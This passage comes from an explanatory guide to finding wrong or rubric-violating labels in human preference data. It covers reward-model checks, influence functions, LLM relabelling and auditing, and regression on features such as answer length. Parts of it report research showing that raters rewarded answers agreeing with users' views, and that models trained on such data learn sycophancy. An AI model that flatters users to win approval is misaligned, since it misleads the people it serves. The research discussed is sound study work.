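
### Conflicts with a reward model

For preference labels, the developer can get these probabilities by training a reward model on the other labels. The Bradley-Terry formula converts the scores the model gives the two answers into the probability of the recorded choice. If the chosen answer scores 1 and the rejected one scores 4, the probability is 1 / (1 + e^−(1 − 4)), or about 0.047. If the model's probabilities are accurate, raters make such a choice about one time in 21, so the developer flags the label.

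*RE-PO* (2025) proposes a training method that estimates the probability that each label is correct and gives less weight to doubtful ones. In one example, the prompt asked for a single number from 1 to 14 and nothing else. The chosen answer began with the correct number, 13, but continued with a long series of unrelated problems and solutions. The method estimated a probability of about 0.037 that the label was correct. Models rather than people labeled that dataset, but a human rater who read only the first line could easily make the same choice.

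*Clean First, Align Later* (2025), a benchmark of ways to clean preference data, includes two versions of the reward-model check. In one, the developer trains eight reward models on the dataset from different random starting points and averages the chosen answer's lead in score over the rejected one. The developer then treats a fixed percentage of labels, those with the smallest average leads, as wrong, however clean the data are. In the other, a committee of public reward models votes on each label. In both, the developer can remove or reverse the suspect labels. Using eight models reduces chance variation but can't correct an error that all eight learned from the same labels. Public models add evidence from outside the dataset, although they may all favor long answers.

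A label that conflicts with a reward model may be wrong, but the conflict doesn't prove it. *RLTHF* (2025) trained a reward model on all the human labels in Anthropic's HH dataset, in which people compared pairs of chatbot answers for helpfulness or harmlessness. The model's rankings conflicted with 25% of the labels. Reversing these labels improved a language model trained on the data, which suggests that the reversals corrected more errors than they introduced, but not that all the reversed labels were wrong.

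A reward model's accuracy also does not show that its training labels were clean. Wu corrupted increasing shares of the labels used to train several reward models. Corrupting between a sixth and a third of the labels was enough to halve the reward signal, but the usual accuracy measure hardly changed.

### Influence functions on Anthropic's HH data

Influence functions estimate whether a label makes the reward model better or worse on a validation set, a small collection of labels that the developer trusts. The estimate is

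influence = −(gradient of the validation loss)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × (gradient of this label's loss)

The loss measures how badly the model's scores fit the choices, and its gradient gives the change in the loss for a small change in each of the model's parameters. The Hessian, H, describes how the gradient of the training loss changes as the parameters change. Its inverse converts the gradient for one label into the shift in the parameters that giving the label more weight would cause. A positive influence means that this extra weight would increase the validation loss, so the developer flags the labels with the highest influence.

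In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this on 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH. They relabeled a fifth of the pairs so that the longer answer always won, as if R4 had labeled them. This reversed 6.56% of all the labels. Their validation set, called Concise, contained 2,629 pairs in which people had preferred the shorter answer.

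The researchers measured success by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen reversed label ranks as more suspect than a randomly chosen unchanged one. Guessing would score 0.5. Influence scored 0.800, compared with 0.616 for the reward model's confidence in the recorded choice.

An AUC of 0.800 makes the flags seem more useful to a reviewer than they would be. Klie and colleagues advise against using AUC for error detection because it overstates performance when wrong labels are rare. Based on the published figures, finding 80% of the reversed labels would require flagging about 5,500 pairs, of which only 14% would have reversed labels. The true precision may be somewhat higher, since some of the other flagged labels were probably errors by the original raters.

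The comparison with the reward model's confidence was also weak. The reward model matched only about 47% of the choices in the full validation data, so its probabilities were unlikely to be useful. The paper also doesn't say that the confidence scores came from held-out predictions.

Min and colleagues then returned to the original labels. Four people, two of them authors of the study, judged 100 highly ranked pairs and 100 random ones without seeing the recorded choices. They did this for length and again for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user, with a separate validation set for each:

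| Sample of 100 pairs | Recorded choice judged wrong | Judged right | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most suspect for length | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| Random, from the same data | 13 | 69 | 18 |
| Most suspect for sycophancy | 55 | 36 | 9 |
| Random, from the same data | 33 | 59 | 8 |

The ranking was clearly useful, especially for length, but more than a third of the suspect labels in each sample were judged right. A judgment of "wrong" means that other people disagreed with the original choice. It doesn't show that the choice broke a rule, because the instruction was to choose the most helpful and honest response, and Anthropic had let its original raters interpret "helpful" for themselves.

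Estimates of the error rate in HH vary accordingly. The random samples gave 13% and 33% in two parts of the dataset, while *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates 38.97% for HH as a whole. It also estimates 47.77% for SHP, another human preference dataset. If that estimate were right, SHP's labels would be barely more accurate than choosing between two answers at random.

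The results of influence functions depend heavily on the validation set. When Min and colleagues used only pairs in which people had preferred the longer answer, the AUC for finding length-driven labels fell to 0.202, meaning that the method tended to rank those labels among the most valuable. Validation pairs from HelpSteer2 in which people had preferred the shorter answer gave an AUC of only 0.620, probably because the prompts and answers were very different from those in HH. The size of the validation set mattered less, and results improved little beyond about 50 pairs.

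A one-sided validation set can also replace one bias with another. When the researchers reversed the most suspect 9.84% of labels and retrained the reward model, its accuracy rose by 14.2 percentage points on pairs with a short winner but fell by 6.9 on pairs with a long one. The developer can use a set of short winners to find suspect labels, but an adjudicator should decide which ones to change.

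### Relabelling by language models

Developers can also ask language models to label the data again, without training a model on the dataset. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues did this in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2025) with 160 examples from each of four datasets. The task was to decide whether a text was factually consistent with a source. They gave four language models from 2023 and 2024 the same four differently worded prompts for each example, then averaged the 16 resulting probabilities.

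When the models' average favoured a different label from the recorded one, two authors independently judged the example without seeing either label. They then discussed any disagreements.

| Dataset | Models disagreed with the label | Label judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MNBM (summaries) | 39.4% | 16.9% |
| BEGIN (dialogue) | 34.4% | 21.2% |
| VitaminC (fact verification) | 17.5% | 8.1% |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 22.5% | 6.2% |

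These percentages correspond to 182 disagreements, and 84 of them (46%) were errors in the data. Precision rose with the models' confidence. When the models were more than 95% confident in the other label, over two-thirds of the flagged labels were wrong. A developer with little time for review can start with the most confident disagreements.

The researchers also tried correcting training data automatically. They reversed or removed the labels that the models' predictions contradicted with the most confidence, and this improved smaller models trained on the data by up to 4%. Doing the same to random labels did not help. For summaries scored from 1 to 5, they considered a label suspect only if it was more than one point from the models' score, which allows for some ordinary differences in how strictly people score.

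The error rates are probably underestimates, because the authors didn't recheck labels that the models agreed with. Many of the cases they did check were difficult, and agreement between the two authors before discussion was only 0.49 (kappa).

Factual consistency has a fairly clear meaning, so a language model can often apply it without detailed guidelines. But if the developer asks only which of two answers is better, the model must use its own criterion, and a model that rates long answers higher would approve R4's labels. If the developer also provides the relevant clause of the rubric, the model can apply that rule instead.

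### Answering time and other behaviour

A company that runs its own annotation project can use information that public datasets usually lack, such as how long each label took. Peters, Hashemi and Rae (2023), in *Generalizable Error Modeling for Search Relevance Data Annotation Tasks*, studied 42,611 labels from 751 raters, who judged on a five-level scale how well search results for music, videos and apps matched people's queries. Experts who had helped develop the guidelines then audited the labels, so an "error" in this study is a guideline violation, which is close to a rubric departure.

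The Apple researchers trained an ensemble of decision trees to predict these errors. Its inputs included the query's popularity, the rater's recent error rate and experience, the task's position in the session, the time spent on the task and the length of the rater's comment. The AUC was 0.75 for music and 0.65 for the other two applications.

Even with this moderate accuracy, auditors could have caught 80% of the errors in the music data by checking about 3,000 labels in the model's order, instead of 5,000 in random order. Around 10% of the labels were wrong, and the error rate was more than four times as high among the 100 most suspect music labels. At the standard cut-off, however, the published figures imply that only about a fifth of the flagged music labels were wrong. Peters and colleagues recommend showing auditors the selected labels in random order and hiding the predicted probabilities,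 so that auditors don't expect an error.

The models used time on task as one input, but fast ratings aren't always worse. A confused rater may take a long time, and a compliant rater may find a decisive error in the first line. Very short times are easier to interpret. Two 300-word answers take almost two and a half minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so a rater who submits after 15 seconds probably hasn't compared all the facts. R4 could work that fast, because anyone can see at a glance which answer is longer. But if R4 read both answers carefully before choosing the longer one, the timing would look normal.

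A rater's behaviour may also suggest that they used a language model to do the task. They might paste in a long written reason all at once, or spend the same time on short and long pairs. The Community Alignment team removed raters whose written reasons seemed to come from AI. These signs are only suggestive, since a rater may draft a reason in another program or use a chatbot just to correct the grammar. A choice between two answers, without a written reason, contains no such clues.

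Nahum and colleagues write that crowd workers increasingly rely on language models, but the studies they cite date from 2023, so it is unclear how common this is among raters today.

If the developer knows who gave each label, comparing a rater's choices with those of a model can help show whether the rater copied it. Suppose the model and a compliant rater are each right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. The compliant rater would agree with the model on 82% of pairs, while a rater who copied it would agree on all of them. A compliant rater would match the model on 50 pairs in a row only about once in 20,000 times. This calculation overstates the evidence if people and the model tend to make the same mistakes.

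Labels from a language model may follow the rubric, but the developer has still lost the independent human judgement it paid for. If the developer later checks the labels with the same model, the model is likely to repeat its mistakes and confirm the wrong labels.

### When the detector learns the habit

*Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) points out that using a reward model to find bad labels is circular, because the model learned from those labels. The problem is small when only a few raters share a bad habit. Suppose again that R4 supplies a tenth of the labels, this time 100 of 1,000, and that about 115 labels are wrong. In about 68 of these, a compliant rater mistakenly chose the shorter answer, and the model gives those choices a probability of 0.09. It gives a probability of 0.19 to R4's 25 departures and to about 22 similar slips by compliant raters. Flagging every label with a probability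 below 0.2 would catch all 115, but R4's departures already look less suspicious than most ordinary slips.

The detector gets worse as more raters adopt R4's habit. The table shows the probabilities for pairs in which the shorter answer is correct.

| Share of labels from raters who always pick the longer answer | Probability of choosing the longer answer (wrong) | Probability of choosing the shorter answer (correct) |
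|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| 30% | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 80% | 0.82 | 0.18 |

At 30%, a cut-off of 0.2 misses every departure on these pairs. At 50%, the departures look more plausible than the correct labels. At 80%, the detector flags the compliant raters' correct labels and misses the length-driven ones.

Confident learning can fail with even fewer such raters. If they supply 20% of the labels and the developer records choices as "left" and "right", the threshold for a conflict is 0.79. The model gives the shorter, correct answer a probability of only 0.72, so none of the departures caused by length counts as a conflict. If the developer instead records choices as "longer" and "shorter", the threshold for "shorter" falls to 0.56, and all of these departures count as conflicts.

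The choice of label names matters here, as it does with Dawid-Skene, because *Confident Learning* assumes that the chance of an error depends only on the true label. R4's errors fit this assumption only if the labels are "longer" and "shorter", so the developer would again have to suspect that length influenced R4's ratings before choosing those names.

These calculations favor the detector by assuming it can tell which answer has fewer factual errors. A reward model that can't check facts may use length as a substitute, and it could learn to do so even if every rater were compliant. Compliant raters choose the longer answer in 70% of pairs, simply because it is usually correct. A detector that used only length would give every choice of a shorter answer a probability of 0.30 and rank these choices as the most suspect. Three-quarters of them would be correct, and none would be R4's.

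Klie and colleagues found a similar weakness in real data. CoNLL-2003 labels some sports teams as organisations and others as places. Confident learning found none of these inconsistencies, which made up about three-quarters of the errors that were hardest to find. The researchers explain that a model has difficulty recognising a mistake that is common in its training data. A method that used the labels of similar items found 14% of the inconsistencies.

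The developer again needs a standard from outside the pool. This could be about 50 adjudicated pairs in which the shorter answer is correct, used as a validation set for influence functions, or expert audits like those in the study by Peters and colleagues. A model trained on such audits could learn that R4 has a 25% error rate and rank R4's labels as more suspect than those from compliant raters. But R4 always chooses the longer answer, so neither R4's error rate nor the length of the chosen answer separates the 250 departures from the 750 correct labels. Someone has to compare the facts in the two answers to find the departures.

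## How can a label be checked against the text of the rubric?

Statistical methods find unusual labels, but a rubric may allow an unusual label and forbid a common one. To check a label against the rubric, a reviewer needs to know how the rater applied the rubric, but most rating software stores only the final choice. The developer can ask raters for details such as the clause they applied, a separate answer for each criterion, or a written reason. The developer can also have a language model apply the same rubric and compare its labels with the raters'.

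### Recording the clause behind each label

Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues (2024), in *Let Guidelines Guide You*, propose that raters record guidelines instead of labels. In what they call guideline-centred annotation, the rater reads an item and picks the guidelines that apply, without knowing which labels exist. The researchers then use a fixed table to turn each guideline into a label.

Some rating mistakes are easier to diagnose when raters have to cite a rubric clause for each error they mark. If a rater counts spelling mistakes as factual errors, a reviewer will find the factual-error clause cited next to a misspelt word, whereas ordinary software records only the wrong choice. Reviewers can also see when two raters reach the same label for different reasons.

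Ruggeri and colleagues tested the method on 200 sentences from news articles, which raters classified as subjective or objective under 12 guidelines. Two people labelled the sentences in the ordinary way, and two others recorded which guidelines they applied. The guideline pair agreed slightly less on the final label, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.46 against 0.54 on the first 100 sentences and 0.58 against 0.62 on the second 100. Their alpha for the guidelines themselves was only 0.29 and 0.39. In 66 of their 115 disagreements about guidelines, both choices led to the same label, so these cases would have counted as agreements under ordinary labelling.

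The two ordinary raters said they relied more on their own criteria as the study went on and consulted the guidelines mainly for difficult sentences. They may simply have learned the guidelines by then, but their labels can't show whether they had.

The study had only four raters, so it can't separate the effect of the method from differences between people, and it doesn't show that the method produces more accurate labels. Recording guidelines took about 150 minutes per 100 sentences, compared with about 60 for ordinary labelling. If a developer asked for guidelines on a random tenth of the items, labelling would take about 69 minutes per 100 items, although raters might take more care on that tenth than on the rest.

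When a rubric is a decision tree, the rater can record the whole path through it. For *CancerGUIDE* (2025), a benchmark based on guidelines for treating lung cancer, physicians traced each patient's notes through the guidelines' decision tree and wrote down every step. They stopped at a treatment recommendation or, if the notes lacked the information needed, at the last step they could determine. A reviewer who disagrees with the result can look for the first wrong step. Annotating in this detail took an average of 46.5 minutes per case.

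Guideline-centred annotation is harder to use for preference labels, because a rater comparing two answers already knows the result will be a choice between them.

### Computing the label from separate answers

For preference labels, the developer can have the rater answer a question about each criterion and also give an overall label. The software then uses the rubric's rule to compute a label from the separate answers, and flags the pair if that label differs from the rater's overall label.

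Suppose rater R4, who always picks the longer answer, compares two accounts of the first Moon landing. The longer one wrongly dates the landing to 1968, names Michael Collins as the second person to walk on the Moon, and puts the landing site in the Sea of Serenity. The shorter one's only error is the date of the return to Earth. R4 finds all four errors and still chooses the longer answer.

| | Longer answer | Shorter answer |
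|---|---|---|
| Factual errors R4 recorded | 3 | 1 |
| Choice under the rubric's rule | | Preferred |
| R4's overall choice | Preferred | |

R4's entries conflict, so at least one is wrong. An adjudicator checks the four errors to find out which. R4 listed them correctly, so the overall choice departs from the rubric.

Suppose R4 rates 1,000 pairs, and R4's error counts favor the correct answer 90% of the time, like a compliant rater's. The counts will then conflict with R4's choice in 300 pairs, and in all of them R4 chose the longer answer. R4's choice is wrong in 225 of these pairs, so the check finds 90% of R4's 250 departures. In the other 75, the longer answer was correct and R4 miscounted the errors.

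Decomposition finds slips and substituted criteria but misses mistakes in applying the criterion itself. A compliant rater who miscounts will usually choose the answer that the wrong count favours, so the check finds no conflict. If a compliant rater clicked the wrong button on 2% of pairs, the check would flag 20 pairs in 1,000, and the rater would have chosen the longer answer in only about six of them.

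The developer could also replace R4's overall choice with the computed label, which would raise the number of correct labels from 750 to 900. This works only if the rubric has a rule for every combination of answers. InstructGPT's instructions, for example, left some trade-offs to raters. When a rubric does this, the software can safely flag a choice only if the rejected response did at least as well on every criterion and better on at least one.

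In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) built a check of this kind into their rating software. Their raters compared two messages that an AI agent might send on a user's behalf. For each message, they ticked one box if it leaked sensitive information and another if it left out something relevant, then recorded which message they preferred. The software warned raters if they preferred the only message they had marked as leaking, or if they declared a tie between messages with different boxes ticked. Raters could override the warning.

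A live warning lets a rater correct a slip immediately, but the rater can also clear the warning by changing the boxes instead of the preference. R4 would soon learn to record fewer errors for the longer answer. The developer should therefore keep the rater's entries from before the warning appeared.

### Auditing written reasons

Tamber and colleagues also required a written explanation of at least 12 words for every preference, plus at least six words on what was leaked or missing for each ticked box. They then gave the explanations to a language model, Qwen3.6-27B, along with the rater's other entries, the scenario and both messages. The model made four checks:

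- **Quality.** It scored the explanation from 1 to 5 and tagged problems, such as having no specific content or judging only by style.
- **Preference.** It identified the message that the explanation argued for, so that the researchers could compare this with the button the rater had clicked.
- **Boxes.** It looked for clear statements about leaks or omissions that contradicted the ticked boxes.
- **Grounding.** It checked whether each specific claim about the scenario or the messages matched their text.

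Tamber and colleagues prompted the model to audit the rater's work, not to decide which message was better. This suited the project because they regard people's judgements as part of what defines a privacy violation. A rater with an unusual view could still pass by giving a specific, accurate explanation.

The researchers manually reviewed raters with many explanations flagged by the model before removing anyone. If they confirmed that a rater's work was poor, they deleted all of that rater's annotations. The final dataset contains 3,516 annotations from 599 people.

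Manual review was important because each person rated only six pairs. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of good explanations, about 11% of good raters would have at least two flags. Six explanations are also too few to show that a rater has a habit like R4's.

R4 would be easy to find if R4 wrote honest reasons. The audit prompt lists length as an example of judging by style, so the audit would apply that tag to a reason like "the second answer is longer and more detailed". But R4 could give that reason for all 1,000 pairs, so the tag wouldn't show which labels are wrong.

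If R4 recorded more errors in the longer answer but wrote that it had fewer, the audit would find the contradiction. A rater who falsified both the counts and the explanation would be harder to catch. In *PrivacyAlign*, the model could check claims about the messages by reading them. To check whether an answer gives the wrong date for a Moon landing, it would also need a reliable outside source.

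### A language model as a reference rater

A developer can also check labels without auditing reasons, by having a language model label the same items under the same rubric and comparing its labels with the raters'. This model has to apply the project's rule, unlike one that relabels data by its own criterion. The developer first needs to test whether the model applies the rule well enough to serve as a reference.

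In *Auto-Features*, Ventirozos, Nteka and colleagues (2026) did this for a dataset of car advertisements. Raters, most of them master's students, matched each feature mentioned in an advertisement to entries in the manufacturer's catalogue for that car. They usually chose from about 16 entries and could select several.

Ventirozos and colleagues gave the same task to Gemini 3.6 Flash. On 1,301 records, its kappa with the human raters was 0.682. The kappa between two human raters was 0.641, but only 108 tasks had labels from more than one person. Because the samples differed, they claimed only that the model was as reliable as an additional human rater. Even that claim may be slightly too strong, since they also used the 1,301 records to develop the model's prompt.

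The model then labelled all 5,440 records, and the researchers compared its labels with those of each of 44 rater identities. They had decided in advance to flag an identity only if it agreed poorly with both the model and other people. Few identities shared enough tasks with others, and the rule flagged none. The researchers then removed two identities based on the model comparison alone. These were a pilot session with a kappa of 0.03 on 6 records and a rater with a kappa of 0.23 on 24 records, judged against the human reference of 0.64.

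Kappa means little on six records, and the researchers' removals went beyond their own rule. Their manual review of all 30 records gave stronger evidence, showing that both identities had habitually selected groups of unrelated entries. For the word "Alarm", for example, they selected a 12-volt power socket and a leather-trimmed steering wheel. The rubric clearly doesn't allow this, so the researchers concluded that the raters had misread the task.

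The researchers replaced the 30 records with the model's labels. Overall agreement between people and the model rose from 0.687 to 0.693, but removing the lowest scorers would raise it even if the data had not improved. Agreement between people did not change.

The model was also a weaker reference for items where the human rater had selected several entries. It made exactly the same selection as the rater 74.2% of the time when the rater had selected one entry, but only 13.8% of the time when the rater had selected four or more. An audit found that raters caused most of these disagreements by including features that the text only implied or by selecting wrong entries. This may not be true in other projects, so a developer who sees low agreement on complex items should review the items as well as the rater.

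### Can models apply rubrics written for people?

A model may disagree with a rater who followed the rubric because the model misapplied it. In *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators*, Kim, Islamaj and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to mark disease names in medical abstracts and sort them into four categories. They measured its agreement with expert labels by F1, counting a name only if its boundaries and category were both correct. The model scored 0.36 with a short prompt and 0.46 when they added the guidelines the human annotators had used.

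Some of the remaining errors involved conventions that the guidelines didn't state. The experts followed a medical vocabulary that treats "tumor" as a disease name, but the model often skipped the word, which can also mean just a mass of tissue. The vocabulary also abbreviates myotonic dystrophy as "DM", whereas the model treated "MD" as the abbreviation. People learn such conventions in training sessions, where someone corrects their first attempts.

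Kim and colleagues tried to put that training into writing. A language model compared the labels with the experts' on a few abstracts, explained the differences and revised the guidelines, which raised F1 to 0.50. When a person revised the guidelines instead, F1 reached 0.58. Compared with the original guidelines, the human revision raised F1 from 0.22 to 0.51 for disease names that modify another noun, but lowered it from 0.42 to 0.07 for phrases that combine several diseases.

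Newer models do better. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (Kim, Kim and Aizawa, 2026) tested three families of models on three biomedical datasets and found that guidelines helped in every case. On the disease names, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 raised its score from 0.46 with a short prompt to 0.73 with the guidelines. Models also scored higher when they reasoned more before answering.

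Revising the guidelines added only 0.01 to 0.03. In the first round on 10 practice abstracts, GPT-5 wrote a rule for conditions that appear in lists, such as a patient's symptoms. This cut the most common type of missed name from seven cases to one, but revisions also led the model to mark some phrases that the experts hadn't. A developer who revises a rubric for a model should therefore test the new version on items not used in the revision.

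Marking exact phrases is harder than many rating tasks, and several studies found closer agreement between models and experts when both used the same rubric. In *SecRespond* (2026), a benchmark of how AI agents respond to security breaches, model judges and a security expert had a weighted kappa of 0.94, which penalises small differences less than large ones. In *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), which tests the values that agents act on, a model gave the same score as people on 91.8% of 1,080 rubric items. In *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of legal tasks, Qwen3.6-27B, the model Tamber and colleagues used to audit explanations, agreed with legal experts on 79% of items, with an unweighted kappa of 0.589.

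These results depend on the task and the statistic, so a developer can't assume they hold for a new rubric. A model can also have high overall agreement with people and still make a consistent error. In *Agent-ValueBench*, the model most often disagreed with people by giving full credit where they gave partial credit. If a developer used that model as the reference, a rater who correctly gave partial credit would look too strict.

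Models do worse when the rubric leaves more to judgement. Tamber and colleagues carefully labelled 60 messages and compared four models' labels with their own. The models' average kappa was 0.45 on whether a message leaked sensitive information, compared with 0.62 for the majority vote of the paid raters. The best model, GPT-5.5, reached 0.59.

When the researchers showed the models what raters had written about the other message in each pair, the average rose to 0.54. Including this text is useful for judging new messages, but it makes the models less independent as a check on those same raters.

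Stable scores cannot replace this kind of test. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) has two small models score every response three times under one rubric, and measures their consistency separately from their agreement with people. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) describes a study in which two small models gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with those of a human panel.

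### When the model shares the rater's bias

A reference model could also have R4's habit. *SecRespond* lists a preference for longer or more structured answers among the known biases of model judges. Suppose a model chooses correctly in 95% of pairs in which the longer answer is right, but in only 60% of the other pairs. Its overall accuracy is 86%, which looks acceptable. R4 would agree with this model on 81% of pairs and a compliant rater on 79%, so R4 would look like the better rater.

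As with a human rater, the developer can find this problem by testing the model on gold items in which the shorter answer is correct. Decomposing the comparison may also help. The model lists the factual errors in each answer without seeing the other, and ordinary software compares the counts. This stops the model from choosing the longer answer directly, although it might still overlook more errors in long texts.

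Models can also favour whichever answer comes first, so Tamber and colleagues had their models compare each pair in both orders and averaged the scores. According to research summarised in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, models tend to favour their own text, so a developer should avoid using a model to check ratings of its own answers.

### Reasons written after the choice

Ruggeri and colleagues point out that a rater asked for both a label and a guideline can pick the label first and then find a guideline to fit it, so they hide the labels. *PrivacyAlign* put the boxes, the preference and the explanation on one page, so a rater could decide on a preference before ticking any boxes.

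For preference labels, the developer can show the rater one answer at a time and ask for a list of its errors before showing the other. The rater has not yet chosen between the answers, so the list cannot be a defense of that choice. R4 might still overlook errors in long answers, but the developer could measure this as leniency toward length, as in the rating models described earlier.

The developer should also save the first version of every explanation. After *PrivacyAlign*'s raters submitted their entries, the software showed them a language model's summary of the information in each message, and they could revise their work. A revised label may be more accurate because the rater noticed something in the summary that they had missed, but the revised explanation is weaker evidence of how they made the original choice.

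Even an insincere explanation can be useful if a reviewer can check its claims. To justify choosing the longer answer every time, R4 would have to invent or ignore errors in the quarter of pairs where the shorter answer was better. If an adjudicator checked the error lists for 20 random pairs, about five would wrongly favour the longer answer. A compliant rater would average two wrong lists in 20, and most of those would favour the shorter answer.

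## When do unexplained ratings show that raters used another criterion?

Several of the methods so far exposed R4 only after the developer had guessed that length mattered. The rating models needed a term for length, and Dawid-Skene needed labels named "longer" and "shorter". A developer can also work in the other direction, starting from choices that the rubric doesn't explain and looking for a feature that explains them:

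1. Predict each label from the rubric's criteria.
2. Examine the residuals (label minus prediction).
3. Look for an off-rubric feature, meaning a property that the rubric excludes or doesn't mention, that predicts the residuals.
4. Rule out other explanations for the link.
5. Change the feature in an experiment and see whether the choices change.

After the third step, the developer has only a correlation. To conclude that raters broke the rubric, the developer also needs to complete the last two steps and identify a clause of the rubric that the raters violated.

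### A model with two terms

For preference labels, logistic regression can cover the first three steps at once:

P(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × R + c × L))

R is the number of factual errors in answer B minus the number in answer A, so it is positive when the rubric favours A. L is 1 if A is longer and −1 if B is longer. The coefficient b measures how closely the choices follow the rubric, and c measures how closely they follow length. The constant a reflects any tendency to choose the side on which A appears. If raters choose by factual errors alone and the error counts are right, c should be close to 0.

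The developer should fit both terms together, because the longer answer often has fewer errors too, as it does in 75% of R4's pairs. If every pair differs by one error, a model with only the rubric term would estimate R4's b as ln 3, or about 1.1, which would make R4 look like a rather careless judge of facts. Once the model includes length, that term predicts all of R4's choices, and the error counts do not improve the prediction.

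### 260 longer answers out of 400

Pairs in which R is 0 are the easiest to interpret. Suppose another project uses R4's rubric, and adjudicators find 400 pairs in which both answers have the same number of errors. One rater judges each pair, and the longer answer wins 260 times.

If neither length nor anything connected with it affected the choices, the longer answer would win 200 times on average, with a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 10. It won 260 times, which is six standard deviations above that average. Chance would produce such a result only a few times in a billion, so length, or something connected with it, affected the choices. In the model, c is ln(260/140), or about 0.62.

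This doesn't show that any of the 400 labels is wrong, because the rubric allows either choice in a tie, even one based on length. The total also doesn't show how many raters chose by length. A single rater like R4 who judged 120 of the pairs could account for the whole excess, since the longer answer would win about 140 of the other 280.

To find out how many departures the habit causes, the developer has to look at pairs in which the shorter answer has fewer errors. Three habits would each produce 260 wins in the tied pairs but affect the other pairs very differently. The table assumes that raters who ignore length choose correctly 90% of the time when the answers differ by one error.

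| What the raters do | Longer answer chosen when errors are equal | Longer answer chosen when it has one more error |
|---|---|---|
| All sometimes use length, but only to break ties | 65% | 10% |
| All give length some weight in every pair | 65% | 17% |
| Three in ten always pick the longer answer and the rest ignore length | 65% | 37% |

In the first row, the habit causes no departures. The 17% in the second row comes from the logistic model with b = 2.2 and c = 0.62. That model describes a pool of similar raters, so it would be misleading for the third row.

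Sorting the ties by rater identifies the third case. If ten raters judged 40 ties each, three of them would choose the longer answer all 40 times in that case, and the other seven would choose it about 20 times each. If all ten shared the habit, each would choose the longer answer about 26 times. The first two cases look the same on ties, so only the untied pairs can distinguish them.

### Agreement with the user's views

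In an early analysis of this kind, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined which qualities raters had rewarded in Anthropic's HH dataset. The researchers had the language model Claude 2 suggest ways in which two answers might differ, then merged suggestions that meant the same thing. This left 23 features in the main analysis, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. For each of 15,000 answer pairs from the helpfulness part of HH, GPT-4 then recorded which answer had more of each feature or whether they were level.

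A logistic regression on these features predicted 71.3% of the choices in held-out pairs. A 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data predicted about 72%, so the short list of features captured nearly everything the larger model could predict. No single feature dominated, and the strongest ones changed an answer's chance of winning by about six percentage points, for example from 50% to 56%. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was among the strongest, although truthfulness also helped an answer win.

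Correlated features make this result harder to interpret. Sharma and colleagues used separate features for agreement with views the user stated and views the user implied. An answer that agrees with one often agrees with the other, so the regression had trouble separating their effects, and the researchers reported a combined effect. They also refitted the model without a sixth of the data, and without individual features. Agreement with the user ranked near the top each time, but authoritativeness ranked higher in some versions.

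A larger problem is that the features omit some properties and combine others. Some questions asked which answer was more concise, informative or rigorous, but none asked which was longer, so any effect of length would be attributed to another feature. "Agrees with the user's preferences" covers both flattery and helpfulness. If a user mentions being vegetarian, an answer with vegetarian recipes agrees better with the user's preferences, and a rater judging helpfulness should choose it.

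HH's raters could interpret "helpful" for themselves, so many of these choices couldn't have broken a rule. A developer can use the analysis to see what a model trained on HH is likely to learn, but not to identify which raters ignored their instructions.

### Assertive answers and missed errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) changed the suspected feature instead of only measuring it. They gave language models hidden instructions to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. They also instructed models to use simple or complex language. Crowd workers then checked the answers for several kinds of error. For factual errors, they were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google.

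The researchers checked about 300 of the 1,500 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table gives the share of answers marked as factually wrong, leaving out answers that refused the request:

| Style of answer | Marked wrong by crowd workers | Marked wrong by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

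The crowd workers found the fewest errors in assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. But the researchers' percentages are rough. They come from about 6 of 48 cautious answers and 14 of 57 assertive ones, and chance could produce a gap that large more than one time in ten. The researchers were also testing their own hypothesis. The safer conclusion is that crowd workers marked fewer errors in assertive answers even though there is no sign that those answers were more accurate.

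These raters may have looked for factual errors, as instructed, and missed more of them when the writing sounded confident. In that case, they didn't substitute another criterion, although their ratings still depart from the rubric. R4 did substitute one, because R4 doesn't use the facts at all.

The two-term model can help tell these cases apart if the developer fits it once with the raters' own error counts and once with an adjudicator's. Suppose assertive wording makes raters overlook errors and has no other effect. Their own counts already contain that bias, so assertiveness would add little to the first model, but it would get a positive coefficient in the second. If assertiveness matters in both models, raters are probably rewarding it directly as well.

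Hosking and colleagues found another sign that raters don't judge criteria separately. They showed some workers an answer that a model had written for a different prompt. Such an answer is irrelevant, but its factual accuracy doesn't depend on the prompt. Although the instructions told workers to judge facts regardless of the request, they marked these answers as having more factual errors and self-contradictions. In a regression, the effect of irrelevance would therefore appear as an effect of inaccuracy.

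In a separate part of the study, one group marked ten types of error and another scored the same answers for overall quality. When the researchers predicted the quality scores from the errors, refusing a reasonable request lowered scores the most, while factual errors and misstatements of the user's request lowered them much less. The researchers had told the second group to use whatever criteria they thought important, so giving little weight to facts didn't violate their instructions. If the rubric had been about factual errors, the same weights would be strong evidence that the raters had departed from it.

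### Finding features that nobody listed

Both of these studies could find only the effects of features fixed before the analysis. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, let the data supply the list. Their method has four stages:

1. Convert each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one answer's embedding from the other's.
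2. Train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to rebuild these differences from 32 features, of which about four are active in a typical pair.
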